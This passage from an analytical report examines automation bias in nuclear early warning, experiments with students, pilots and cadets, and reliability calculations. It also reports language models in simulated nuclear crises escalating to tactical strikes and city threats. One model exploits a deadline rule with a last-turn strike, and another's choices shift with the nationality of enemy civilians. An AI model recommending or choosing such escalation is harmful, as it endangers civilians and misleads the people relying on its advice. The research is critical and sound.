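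Skitka concluded that people in the simulated flights failed to check the gauges. Designers may be able to reduce this problem by putting the raw sensor readings next to the software's conclusion, as NORAD's boards did in June 1980. But the students with the written scenarios had no other work to do and received exact reliability figures. Nobody can give a warning officer a tested figure for how well software recognizes a nuclear attack.

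Another tendency appeared in a nuclear power plant scenario where either a computer or the gauges indicated that an emergency shutdown was needed, while the other indicated that nothing was wrong. Students tended to follow whichever source called for the shutdown, regardless of its reliability, and did so most when failing to act could release radiation. Shutting down a reactor is the cautious choice, but a warning officer may have no equally safe option. An officer who thinks mostly about the consequences of ignoring a real attack might pass on a doubtful warning for the same reason.

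### When a second person is watching

Nuclear forces rely heavily on having a second person present. Skitka tested a version of this safeguard with 48 students who worked alone and 48 pairs. In each pair, the co-pilot helped monitor the display while solving multiplication problems. The pairs did not make significantly fewer errors of either kind than the individuals.

Both members of a pair saw the same screen and received the same wrong instruction, so the aid's fault could mislead both at once. The experiment therefore gives reason to worry about two officers who share one console and one computer's conclusions. It is weaker evidence about launch crews, in which each officer has to turn a key, and weaker still about a conference between command posts that receive separate data. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 ended because officers had another source to consult. The co-pilots also had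 one but evidently did not use it enough.

### Knowledge of AI and willingness to follow it

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used a military task and a far larger sample of about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Respondents had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct, and also varied whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained.

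The researchers also asked respondents about their knowledge of AI, exposure to it and experience using it, and combined the answers into an index. People at the bottom of the index changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people with a modest background in AI and fell to 16 percent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

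This curve measures reliance on AI rather than error, so it also counts people who switched because good advice corrected their mistake. The average respondent got only 2.65 of five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so taking advice was often sensible. The top of the curve also depends on few people, since about three quarters of respondents scored below a third of the maximum on the index, and only 25 answered both knowledge questions perfectly.

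A more useful comparison is between switches that corrected a mistake and switches that created one. Among respondents who had done poorly in practice, corrections made up about half of these switches for those with little AI background and nearly 70 percent for those with the most. Knowledge of AI may have helped them judge the advice, although people who know more about AI probably differ in other ways.

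Respondents also seemed to judge machines and people by different standards. They followed a well-tested human analyst more often than a well-tested algorithm, but when the adviser was still being tested, they followed the algorithm more often than the human. The description of testing affected people who already trusted AI much more than those who did not. A respondent with a perfect practice score switched answers after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for one who got every practice answer wrong.

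### West Point cadets and the public

The same researchers, with a colleague at the US Military Academy at West Point, then gave the test to future army officers (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*). In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a small amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university.

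Cadets might have been more prone to automation bias than the public, because officers feel pressure to decide quickly and may not know how AI fails, or less prone to it, because West Point teaches them about military technology, decision-making and AI. Either way, Kahn and colleagues expected cadets to reject good AI advice less often than the public.

Respondents had to identify an aircraft from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. Each completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten timed test rounds. The researchers counted errors only for AI advice in the five easier rounds, where respondents could check the picture against a guide.

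| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice answers correct | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of those rounds in which the advice was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when advice was correct, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The adjusted figures are the most informative because they give the rate at which people followed advice when it was wrong. They also account for differences in age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI. Cadets followed wrong advice about one time in 12, and the public nearly one time in five. Both rates would be higher among people whose first answer differed from the advice, since anyone who had already made the same mistake had no reason to switch.

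The expected difference in distrust did not appear, but the experiment was a poor test of it. The number of rounds counted matches the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so the count seems to include rounds in which the person and the algorithm agreed from the start. A cadet who correctly identified an aircraft and kept that answer when the algorithm agreed would apparently count as having rejected good advice. Cadets were usually right in practice, so many of the 229 supposed rejections probably involved no distrust.

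Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI can reduce automation bias, but acknowledge that they have not proved it. Cadets knew more about AI than the young members of the public did, and were more doubtful of it. On balance, cadets disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public group agreed. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still being tested, and it made little difference whether the adviser was human. Testing had no significant effect on how often the public group switched.

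General knowledge of AI is a less likely explanation, because neither AI background nor attitudes to AI significantly predicted errors once the analysis accounted for whether someone attended West Point. Other differences between the cadets and the public may have mattered. West Point selects its students carefully, and they may have cared more about identifying military aircraft. All the cadets attended an American academy, whereas the public sample came from nine countries. The cadets also took the test in 2025, three years after the public, by which time chatbots had become far more familiar.

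The result is encouraging for training because it is evidence against the idea that military life inevitably makes people defer to machines. But it doesn't show whether a particular course helps. To learn that, the Army would need to give the course to a randomly chosen half of a class and test everyone afterwards.

### Accurate machines and rare alarms

As software improves, its remaining mistakes can become harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. This is probably because an aid that sometimes fails gives people a reason to keep checking.

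This problem is worse in nuclear warning because serious alarms are so rare. The students in the flight experiment encountered a missing or wrong instruction about every five and a half minutes, and most still followed wrong ones. In 1980, NORAD estimated that there were two or three false messages a year, so an officer working one of several shifts might go a year without seeing one. Officers therefore get almost no practice outside exercises in deciding when to overrule the computer, and little feedback on whether they would do it well.

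Suppose a warning program makes ten serious errors a year and officers catch 90 percent of them, leaving one uncaught (the numbers are invented). If a better program makes only two errors a year, but officers have become complacent and catch only half, one still goes uncaught. Had the officers stayed as alert as before, the number of uncaught errors would have fallen by 80 percent. An evaluation therefore has to test the software and its users together.

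The rarity of real attacks can also make officers more skeptical. Every past warning of a massive attack on the United States was false, and an officer who knows this has good reason to doubt the next one, even if it is true.

### Distrust of good advice

Researchers call the unwarranted rejection of good automated advice "algorithm aversion". Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier work in which people distrusted a system more after it failed, even if it was normally reliable.

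Kahn and colleagues use the *Vincennes* as an example of algorithm aversion, arguing that the crew rejected a correct identification by the ship's Aegis system. The example fits imperfectly because the crew misreported the system's data, which is different from reading a correct answer and refusing to believe it.

Kahn and colleagues also cite research in which people blamed harmful inaction less than harmful action, and suggest that this may be why automation bias gets more attention than aversion. Both matter for nuclear warning, because training that makes officers more skeptical of computers could also lead them to dismiss a true warning. Skitka does not report whether the students who learned to resist wrong instructions also began to reject correct ones.

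### What reduced the errors

| Remedy | People tested | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching people about both errors | Students | 2.59 of 6 wrong instructions followed, against 3.84 with normal training; no effect on missed events |
| Telling people they must verify every instruction | Students | No significant effect |
| Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction | Students | No significant effect |
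| Having a second crew member | Students | No significant effect |
| Imposing accountability | Pilots | No significant effect |
| Stating reliability and showing both sources together | Students reading scenarios | No overall preference for the computer |

Teaching students about automation bias had the clearest effect. It cut the number of wrong instructions they followed by about a third, though they still followed more than two of the six. It did not reduce the number of events they missed, perhaps because people can question a wrong instruction but have nothing to question when the system is silent. Training alone would therefore be a poor safeguard against a missed attack.

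Mosier and colleagues found that holding pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance, but pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers noticed this only after the experiment, so careful pilots may just have been more likely to describe themselves as accountable. If feeling accountable does matter, commanders cannot create that feeling just by announcing that someone will answer for mistakes, since officers at Malmstrom cheated even though the missile force had plenty of inspections and punishments.

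Experiments have tested the effect of showing uncertainty less fully. Students used reliability figures sensibly when the figures appeared next to both sources of information, and cadets paid attention to whether an adviser had been fully tested. Neither experiment tested a display that changed its stated confidence as new data arrived, which is what a warning officer would need. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encouraged people to verify the output independently. The review also found that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations could increase misplaced trust.

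### From volunteers to nuclear crews

None of these experiments tested nuclear crews. The participants most similar to nuclear crews were airline-style pilots, who had relevant expertise but a different job, and cadets, who may become officers but had little experience of command. The cadets were volunteers, and more than half of those invited did not complete the survey.

Low stakes could distort the results in either direction. A warning officer whose mistake could start a war has more reason to check again than a student who loses nothing by misidentifying an aircraft. But fear, noise and a deadline could make the officer check less carefully, as happened on the *Vincennes*. Officers would also usually confer with others, whereas most participants decided alone.

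The experiments probably overstate how well officers would catch a system's errors, because the advice was wrong so often. In the aircraft surveys, about half of the recommendations were wrong by design, a much higher error rate than any armed force would accept. If people become less watchful when a system is consistently accurate, officers using a very reliable one might catch a smaller share of its errors than these volunteers did.

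The surveys of the public and cadets also tested only errors of commission. Respondents always made their own identification before seeing any advice, so the surveys could not measure how often people would miss something that a machine had failed to flag. Warning officers, unlike the respondents, normally see the machine's output first.

In the harder rounds, the picture hid one of the three identifying features completely, so respondents could not verify the advice. Horowitz and Kahn found that respondents switched slightly more often in these rounds. The early minutes of a missile warning are similar, because satellites report a launch before ground radars can confirm it. Keeping a person in charge at that point preserves their authority but gives them no independent evidence.

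Commanders could get better evidence by inserting wrong software output into warning exercises, without telling the crews, and recording how many crews caught it. The exercises would have to run on a separate system, because NORAD's false alarm of November 1979 began with test data on a live system.

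## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

The aircraft surveys measured how people respond to advice, not what a real system would recommend, because researchers decided in advance when the advice would be wrong. Other researchers have begun to study what real systems recommend by giving imaginary nuclear crises to large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

In most of these studies, researchers tell a model to act as a state's leader or adviser and give it a written description of the crisis and a list of available actions, from doing nothing to using nuclear weapons. They score each choice by how far it escalates the conflict. Some studies ask single questions, while others are wargames in which the model plays many turns against an opponent. The model handles no sensor data in either format, so the results are about recommending a response, not detecting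 an attack.

### Early experiments

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) scored the choices of five off-the-shelf models in simplified conflicts. The models tended to get into arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with national security experts in a two-move wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. They differed systematically on the rest, in ways that depended on which model the researchers used and how they used it. The models' aggressiveness changed depending on whether they wrote out a discussion among the players or only stated the team's decision. The discussions contained little real interaction, and the models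 could not reproduce the effects of the players' backgrounds.

### Payne's 21 games

The most detailed wargame so far is in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers based loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

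On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from a ladder of 30 actions that Payne adapted from the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. Payne gave each action a score, but the models saw only the descriptions. These are some of the rungs.

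| Score | Action |
|---|---|
| −95 | Surrender unconditionally |
| 0 | Return all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| 100 | Fight an all-out conventional war |
| 125 | Announce that nuclear weapons are "under consideration" |
| 450 | Hit a military target with a tactical nuclear weapon |
| 725 | Carry out several tactical nuclear strikes |
| 850 | Target major cities and demand surrender |
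| 950 | Prepare a strategic strike and give a last warning |
| 1000 | Attack the capital and population centers |

The next table gives the results for each model. The percentages count a game against itself as two appearances, so each model has 14.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached 450 or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached 850 or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
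| Reached 1000 | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Average action without a deadline | 187 | 183 | 78 |
| Average action with a deadline | 198 | 180 | 200 |
| Wins against other models without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins against other models with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

Gemini was the only model that deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, on the fourth turn of a game whose scenario warned of an imminent enemy strike. GPT-5.2 reached the top rung twice, but only because a rule that simulated accidents randomly moved some nuclear-level actions one to three rungs higher. It had chosen 950 in one game and 725 in the other.

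No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. The most conciliatory action they chose was returning to the starting positions, which they did 45 times. Nuclear escalation seldom made an opponent retreat. After an action at 450 or above, the other side de-escalated 14 percent of the time by one of Payne's counts and 18 percent by another.

### What the 95 percent figure counts

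In Payne's most quoted result, 20 of the 21 games (95 percent) involved tactical nuclear use. The exception was the game GPT-5.2 played against itself, in which neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

But "tactical nuclear use" here means any action scoring 450 or more, and the actions at 850 and 950 are threats. A player could threaten the enemy's cities without firing anything and still be counted as using a nuclear weapon. Payne reports that a state made such a threat three times before either side had crossed the tactical threshold. The headline number is therefore an upper limit. If no strike followed in those games, the true figure could be as low as 17 of 21, which is still high at 81 percent.

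King's College London's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), added to the confusion. Its headline is about signaling, but it also quotes Payne saying that 95 percent of games saw tactical nuclear use. The study reports that both sides engaged in nuclear signaling in 95 percent of games, and that an action at 450 or above also occurred in 95 percent.

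Counting whole games also makes nuclear use look more routine than it was, because a long game counts even if it includes only one such action. The models chose an action at 450 or above 28 times in roughly 600 moves, excluding final turns.

### The effect of deadlines

Twelve of the games had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns. The other nine had only a general limit of 40 turns. GPT-5.2 reached 450 or higher in all eight of its appearances with a deadline, but in only one of its six without one. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind and reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover". It launched a tactical nuclear strike and won.

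Payne concludes that a model can seem safely restrained under one time frame and become dangerous under another. He acknowledges that he could not fully separate the deadline from the rest of the scenario, which is a serious limitation because the deadline games often had higher stakes and more alarming instructions. In one scenario, the instructions stated that success "requires decisive nuclear action". In another, they stated that when the alternative was national annihilation, "all options must be considered". Payne mentions that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds of the first scenario, when nothing enforced the deadline, which is some evidence that the deadline itself mattered.

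The scoring could also produce a deadline effect. The player who chose the higher rung gained territory, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won. A nuclear strike on the last turn could therefore win the game, leaving the enemy no turn to retaliate. GPT-5.2 may have been playing the game well, but a winning move in the game isn't necessarily good advice for a real leader, who would have to live with the consequences.

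### Tests of newer models

The three companies have since released newer models, and a much larger test is now available. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models, contains 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. Of these, 76 concern escalation in a crisis, and the rest are divided equally among arms control, proliferation and non-proliferation. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and broader test by the same two organizations, examined the foreign-policy preferences of seven models.

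Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) reports on about 380,000 responses from eight leading models. Some models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in about 23 percent of their answers to the escalation scenarios, while others did so in 8 percent. Models that behaved alike on escalation often differed on arms control.

These rates do not contradict Payne's much higher one, because players have many chances to escalate in each game. Suppose each of two players had an independent 8 percent chance of choosing a nuclear option at every decision. Payne's deadline games averaged 11 turns, and in a game of that length the two players would make 22 decisions. The chance of at least one nuclear choice would be 1 − 0.92²², or about 84 percent.

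The models' choices depended heavily on which country they were advising. They chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of responses when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Scale AI warns that this effect could reflect either bias or legitimate differences between the countries' situations. Adding sentences that increased the pressure for a nuclear strike had less effect, changing the rate by no more than about 8 points, and five of the eight models showed no statistically significant change.

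In an informal test, *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) tried to rule out the second explanation by changing only the countries' names. Models were asked whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 of their own civilians, if the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose to strike in 0 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American, 13 of 32 when they were French and 27 of 32 when they were Chinese. It struck China in 10 of 12 runs when playing the United States, but never struck the United States when playing China. The pattern was weaker in another Claude model, Haiku 5.5, and did not appear in a third, Opus 5.5. The test was small and did not involve a nuclear decision, but it suggests that a military could get different advice if it replaced one model with another from the same company.

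Models also answered inconsistently. When the benchmark's researchers asked the same escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43 percent of questions on average, ranging from 25 percent for the least consistent model to 72 percent for the most consistent. Individual answers were more consistent than these figures suggest, since a model that gave its most common answer 85 percent of the time would give it on all five runs only about 44 percent of the time. But an official who asks once cannot tell whether the answer is the usual one.

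### Why the models escalate

Some of the escalation may come from the design of the games. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe a wargame they ran at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, in which models played two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute. The models set their own aims and wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. They avoided war, and did so again after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. The researchers then told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

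League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They suggest that the objective caused the escalation, but they do not know whether their first two versions were more peaceful than Payne's games because they had no objective or because they used free-form moves.

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. Territory shifted toward the player on the higher rung in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead ended the game. A player who made a concession to an aggressive opponent would have lost territory immediately. This explains the unused concessions more simply than Payne's suggestion that training may have taught models to escalate but not to give in. Victory depended on territory, so the number of people killed did not affect who won.

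The prompts also encouraged escalation. Payne told the model playing one leader that three allies would reconsider their security commitments if the leader backed down. Another leader's profile described a risk-taker prone to dramatic gestures, so a model that escalated in this role may have been following its instructions.

But the rules and prompts cannot fully explain the models' behavior, because different models behaved differently under the same ones. In the scenario about wavering allies, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities in a 16-turn game, whereas GPT-5.2 playing itself stayed at nuclear signaling for 40 turns. The models also kept their distinctive styles when they switched sides. These differences therefore probably come from the models themselves, though the game may account for much of the high overall level of escalation.

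Those differences may come from training. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, two specialists whom League and Dawson quote, argue that the text used to train models contains far more reasoning about coercion and nuclear war than about de-escalation. Payne also points to Cold War writing that treated tactical nuclear weapons as usable. He suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from a later stage of training, in which people rate a model's answers and reward harmless ones. Outsiders cannot confirm this without access to the companies' training details.

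Models may also repeat history instead of assessing the current situation. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened. A model that does this would be a poor adviser in a new kind of crisis.

Models may also escalate because they treat the crisis as a game. In one deadline scenario, GPT-5.2 wrote that "endgame logic dominates" and that it was losing on "the only victory metric (territory)". It might answer differently if told that an official would act on its advice, but none of these experiments tested that.

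Payne spread 21 games over seven scenarios, and so could rarely repeat a game to see whether it would end the same way. More repetition would help, but League and Dawson point out that it cannot reveal a bias that every copy of a model shares. If several military staffs consulted the same model, that bias would be a common-cause failure. League and Dawson propose running one scenario a few hundred times with one fixed model, varying only whether the model has an assigned goal and whether it chooses from a menu.

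### Comparison with human players

Payne calls the models' use of nuclear weapons remarkably high by historical standards. No country has used one in war since 1945, but the leaders in past crises faced real consequences. People playing the same game would be a fairer comparison, but Payne had no human players. League and Dawson observe that wargames strongly bias human players toward action too. The format may also matter. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, cites a 2021 study which found that wargames with heavy computer automation were more likely to lead to nuclear use.

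The comparison by Lamparth and colleagues is therefore more informative, even though its models are old. Payne summarizes it as showing that models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. The study's own account is more qualified. Models and experts agreed on half the actions, and the results depended strongly on the setup, so the study does not show a fixed difference between people and machines.

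Nobody knows the best move in most nuclear crises, so neither human players nor models provide a correct answer to compare against. Researchers can measure how often a model recommends a nuclear strike, but not how often that recommendation is wrong. The low agreement between repeated runs would also be easier to interpret alongside the same figure for human advisers.

### Games and real decisions

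Language models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions, Payne said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). He agreed with the usual objection to these studies: "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos." The false intelligence report about a Chinese ship's cargo shows how a model's output can still reach commanders. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that AI could raise the risk of nuclear war by amplifying people's blind spots, speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information.

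These results are a good reason to test models before officials rely on them, but a model's choice in a game is not a forecast of a launch. A president would hear from advisers and choose among strikes that planners had already prepared. A biased model would more likely influence the planning or the intelligence summary. None of these studies had a person review the model's advice before the decision, so they do not show how much of it people would accept.

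Some specialists think simulations are useful to leaders. Peters (2026), in *AI in the nuclear fight?*, argues that AI could help people understand how conflicts escalate, but that people must make the decision to use nuclear weapons. League and Dawson note that models can play hundreds of games in hours, far faster than human players could. Payne suggests using such games to look for weaknesses in alliances and deterrence arrangements.

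How well this would work depends partly on whether models can predict an opponent's moves. Payne's results are mixed. Claude's forecasts came within 50 points of the opponent's actual move 66 percent of the time, GPT-5.2's 59 percent and Gemini's 51 percent. But the worst errors could come at critical moments. On the last turn of one game, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would fight an all-out conventional war, and GPT-5.2 launched nuclear strikes instead. Gemini had relied on its opponent's record of restraint, a mistake that human analysts also make.

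Matlin (2026), in *Position*, would restrict these games to testing the models themselves, and opposes using them to inform military planning or crisis response without an auditable case that they are safe. Among other dangers, Matlin warns that when a language model also decides the outcome of each move, its text determines both what a state attempts and whether it succeeds. Payne avoided this by calculating outcomes from fixed rules, but his players' success still depended on assumptions he wrote into those rules.

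## Comparing human and machine error by calculation

Comparing a machine with the people it would replace requires knowing how often each makes mistakes, and nobody has good figures for either in nuclear decisions. Calculation can still show which figures matter most and how good a machine would have to be. The inputs below are illustrative unless they come from a named source. Hellman, who applied engineering risk analysis to nuclear deterrence, argues that even estimates good only to one or two orders of magnitude can be useful.

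### How likely an alarm is to be real

Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack is 1 in 1,000 a year. The warning system detects 99 percent of attacks and produces one serious false alarm a decade. Over 100,000 years there would be 100 attacks, 99 true alarms and 10,000 false ones, so only about 1 percent of alarms would be real. If *a* is the yearly chance of attack, *d* the share of attacks the system detects and *f* the number of false alarms a year, then

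share of alarms that are real = *ad* / (*ad* + *f*).

As with screening for rare personnel problems, a good detector still produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for hardly ever happens.

| Illustrative case | Chance of attack | Rate of false alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 10 years | 1% |
| Detection rises to 99.99% | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 10 years | 1% |
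| Ten times fewer false alarms | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100 years | 9% |
| A hundred times fewer false alarms | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 1,000 years | 50% |
| One-month crisis | 1 in 20 that month | 1 in 10 years | 86% |
| One-month crisis with more false alarms | 1 in 20 that month | 1 a year | 37% |

In the starting case, a machine that launched on every serious alarm would make about 100 mistaken launches for each justified one. Detecting more real attacks would hardly change this ratio. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) suggests that artificial intelligence could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks, and reducing false alarms would do far more to make a warning believable. That benefit might take time, because false alarms have been more common when a warning system is new (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2016).

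A machine could also wait for a second sensor. Suppose radar confirms 99 percent of real attacks and only one in 1,000 of the satellites' false alarms. An alarm that both sensors report would then have a 91 percent chance of being real. This is the argument for dual phenomenology, which works equally well for people and software, provided that the two sensors do not err for the same reason.

### What changes in a crisis

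Lowther and McGiffin would switch their system to automatic in a crisis, when an alarm is more likely to be real but the standard of evidence may also be lower. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Blair as writing that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radar and strategic intelligence, and that any two could justify high confidence in an attack, so high tension and one faulty sensor could look like a confirmed attack. In a crisis, NORAD was also prepared to treat the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack. Both practices would increase the number of false alarms that count as serious, as in the last row of the table.

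In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) used NORAD's data to estimate that, under a launch-on-warning policy, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises. Barrett and colleagues also estimated how often such crises happen and how likely leaders would be to launch in response to a false alarm. Their best guess was one crisis between the United States and Russia every 50 years, lasting 13 to 30 days. They put the chance of a mistaken launch by either country at about 2 percent a year on average, with a median of 0.9 percent and a 90 percent range from 0.02 to 7 percent. Crises accounted for about half the risk, although they would take up less than 1 percent of the time.

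The researchers acknowledge that the human part of this estimate is mostly guesswork. No leader has ever launched on a false alarm, and the researchers knew of only one who had considered it, Yeltsin in 1995. From that single case, their formula gives an average chance of one in three that a leader would launch on a serious false alarm in calm times. They had no cases for crises, so they treated every probability from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. An advocate of automation cannot use these numbers as a measured human error rate.

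The model's treatment of time is more useful. If officers take an average of *y* minutes to resolve a suspicious signal, and resolution times follow an exponential distribution, the chance that the signal is still unresolved after *w* minutes is e^(−*w*/*y*). *Appendix and Supplement* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) gives 3.5 minutes as the most likely average. It allows American leaders about 20 minutes to decide after an apparent launch from Russia, but only about three after one from a nearby submarine. With these figures, 0.3 percent of false signals of a launch from Russia would still be unresolved at the deadline, compared with 40 percent for a submarine launch.

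If software halved the average resolution time, the first figure would fall to about 0.001 percent and the second to 16 percent. This is a good argument for decision support, which does not require giving a machine any authority to launch. But the result depends on resolution times being exponentially distributed, which Barrett and colleagues had no data to check. If a few signals are much harder to resolve than the rest, software that speeds up the easy ones will help less.

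### Two people, or two copies of a program

If two people each make a critical mistake once in 1,000 tasks, and their mistakes are independent, both err on the same task once in a million. If a tenth of each person's mistakes instead have a cause that affects them both, such as an error in a checklist, they fail together about once in 10,000 tasks (1/10 × 1/1,000), a hundred times as often.

| Illustrative arrangement | How often all of them fail together |
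|---|---|
| Two people, independent mistakes | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Two people, a tenth of mistakes shared | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Three people, a tenth of mistakes shared | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Two copies of a program that errs once in 1,000 tasks | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two copies of a program that errs once in 10,000 tasks | 1 in 10,000 |

Adding a third person hardly helps, because the shared cause affects that person too. The cheating at Malmstrom and the skipped checks at Minot suggest that a tenth may be too low for crews with the same training and commanders.

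Identical programs share all their design faults, as the Patriot batteries shared their clock error. To match the pair of people who share a tenth of their mistakes, the program would have to make a tenth as many mistakes as either of them. However, engineers who find a fault in software can correct it in every copy.

Lowther and McGiffin propose having several algorithms of different designs check one another. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, shows how much the reliability of such a system depends on whether its programs fail independently. In their example, three programs each get one input in a million wrong, run once a second and decide by majority vote. If their errors are independent, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. Without that assumption, the chance of failure could be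 as high as about 1 percent an hour.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption in an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe. Programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the researchers ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that defeats one program is more likely to defeat the next. Using different designs still improved reliability, but by much less than multiplying the failure rates would suggest. A realistic false attack, like the one on NORAD's screens in 1979, is a hard input.

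Hardware safeguards can also fail together. In 1961 a B-52 broke apart over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. According to Elise Rowan's chapter in Ahn and colleagues, the accident disabled three of the four safety switches on one of the bombs, and the fourth prevented a detonation.

### What testing can prove

If a system fails with probability *p* each time it is used, the chance that it gets through *n* uses without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. We can reject, with 95 percent confidence, any value of *p* that would make such a clean record less than 5 percent likely. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

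*p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. A hundred uses without a failure therefore show only that the failure rate is probably below 3 percent.

Barrett and colleagues applied this test to the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, which passed without a mistaken nuclear war between the United States and Russia. They ruled out a yearly risk above about 8 percent. Extending the test to the 66 years from 1960 to 2025 lowers the limit to about 4.5 percent.

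The record is even weaker evidence of how well people handle each alarm. Suppose they have faced ten serious false alarms and stopped every one. The exact formula, which is better than 3/*n* for small numbers, puts the upper limit on their failure rate at 26 percent, so they could fail at about one alarm in four and still have that record. Undiscovered cases probably would not change this much, since Podvig (2025) is fairly confident that the most serious incidents are known. Human reliability is unproven too, so it would be unfair to reject a machine only because nobody has proved it safe.

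To show that a machine fails no more than once in a million demands, testers would need about three million demands without a failure. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million. If serious alarms came once a decade, three million real demands would take 30 million years.

Simulation removes most of that delay. At a tenth of a second per test, a computer could run three million simulated alarms in three and a half days. A machine that rarely has to make a decision also takes much less time to test. Butler and Finelli compare two systems against a much stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in ten hours. Testing a flight-control system that receives ten inputs a second would take more than a million years, while a system that receives one input a month would need only 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second.

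Making the tests realistic is harder. Littlewood and Strigini point out that test cases must resemble real use statistically, because a program that is reliable in one setting may not be in another. For nuclear warning, someone would have to decide how often the simulation should include odd reflections, equipment faults and enemy deception. Designers cannot include a fault they did not foresee, and three million simulated alarms without the NORAD chip failure would not show how the machine would handle it. Littlewood and Strigini revisited the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), where they wrote that fast computers had made very long tests practical, but that doubt had shifted to the test equipment and the method of judging whether an answer is correct.

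A repair can introduce a new fault, so testers need a fresh run without failures to be confident in the repaired program. The same is presumably true of a machine-learning system after retraining. Some faults are also very hard to find by waiting for them to cause an error. In one set of large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

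These limits do not apply equally to all software. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014), written from a British defense laboratory, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood and Strigini also object to being credited with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The reliability that engineers can demonstrate depends on the system, which may be as simple as a reactor shutdown program with only a few lines of code.

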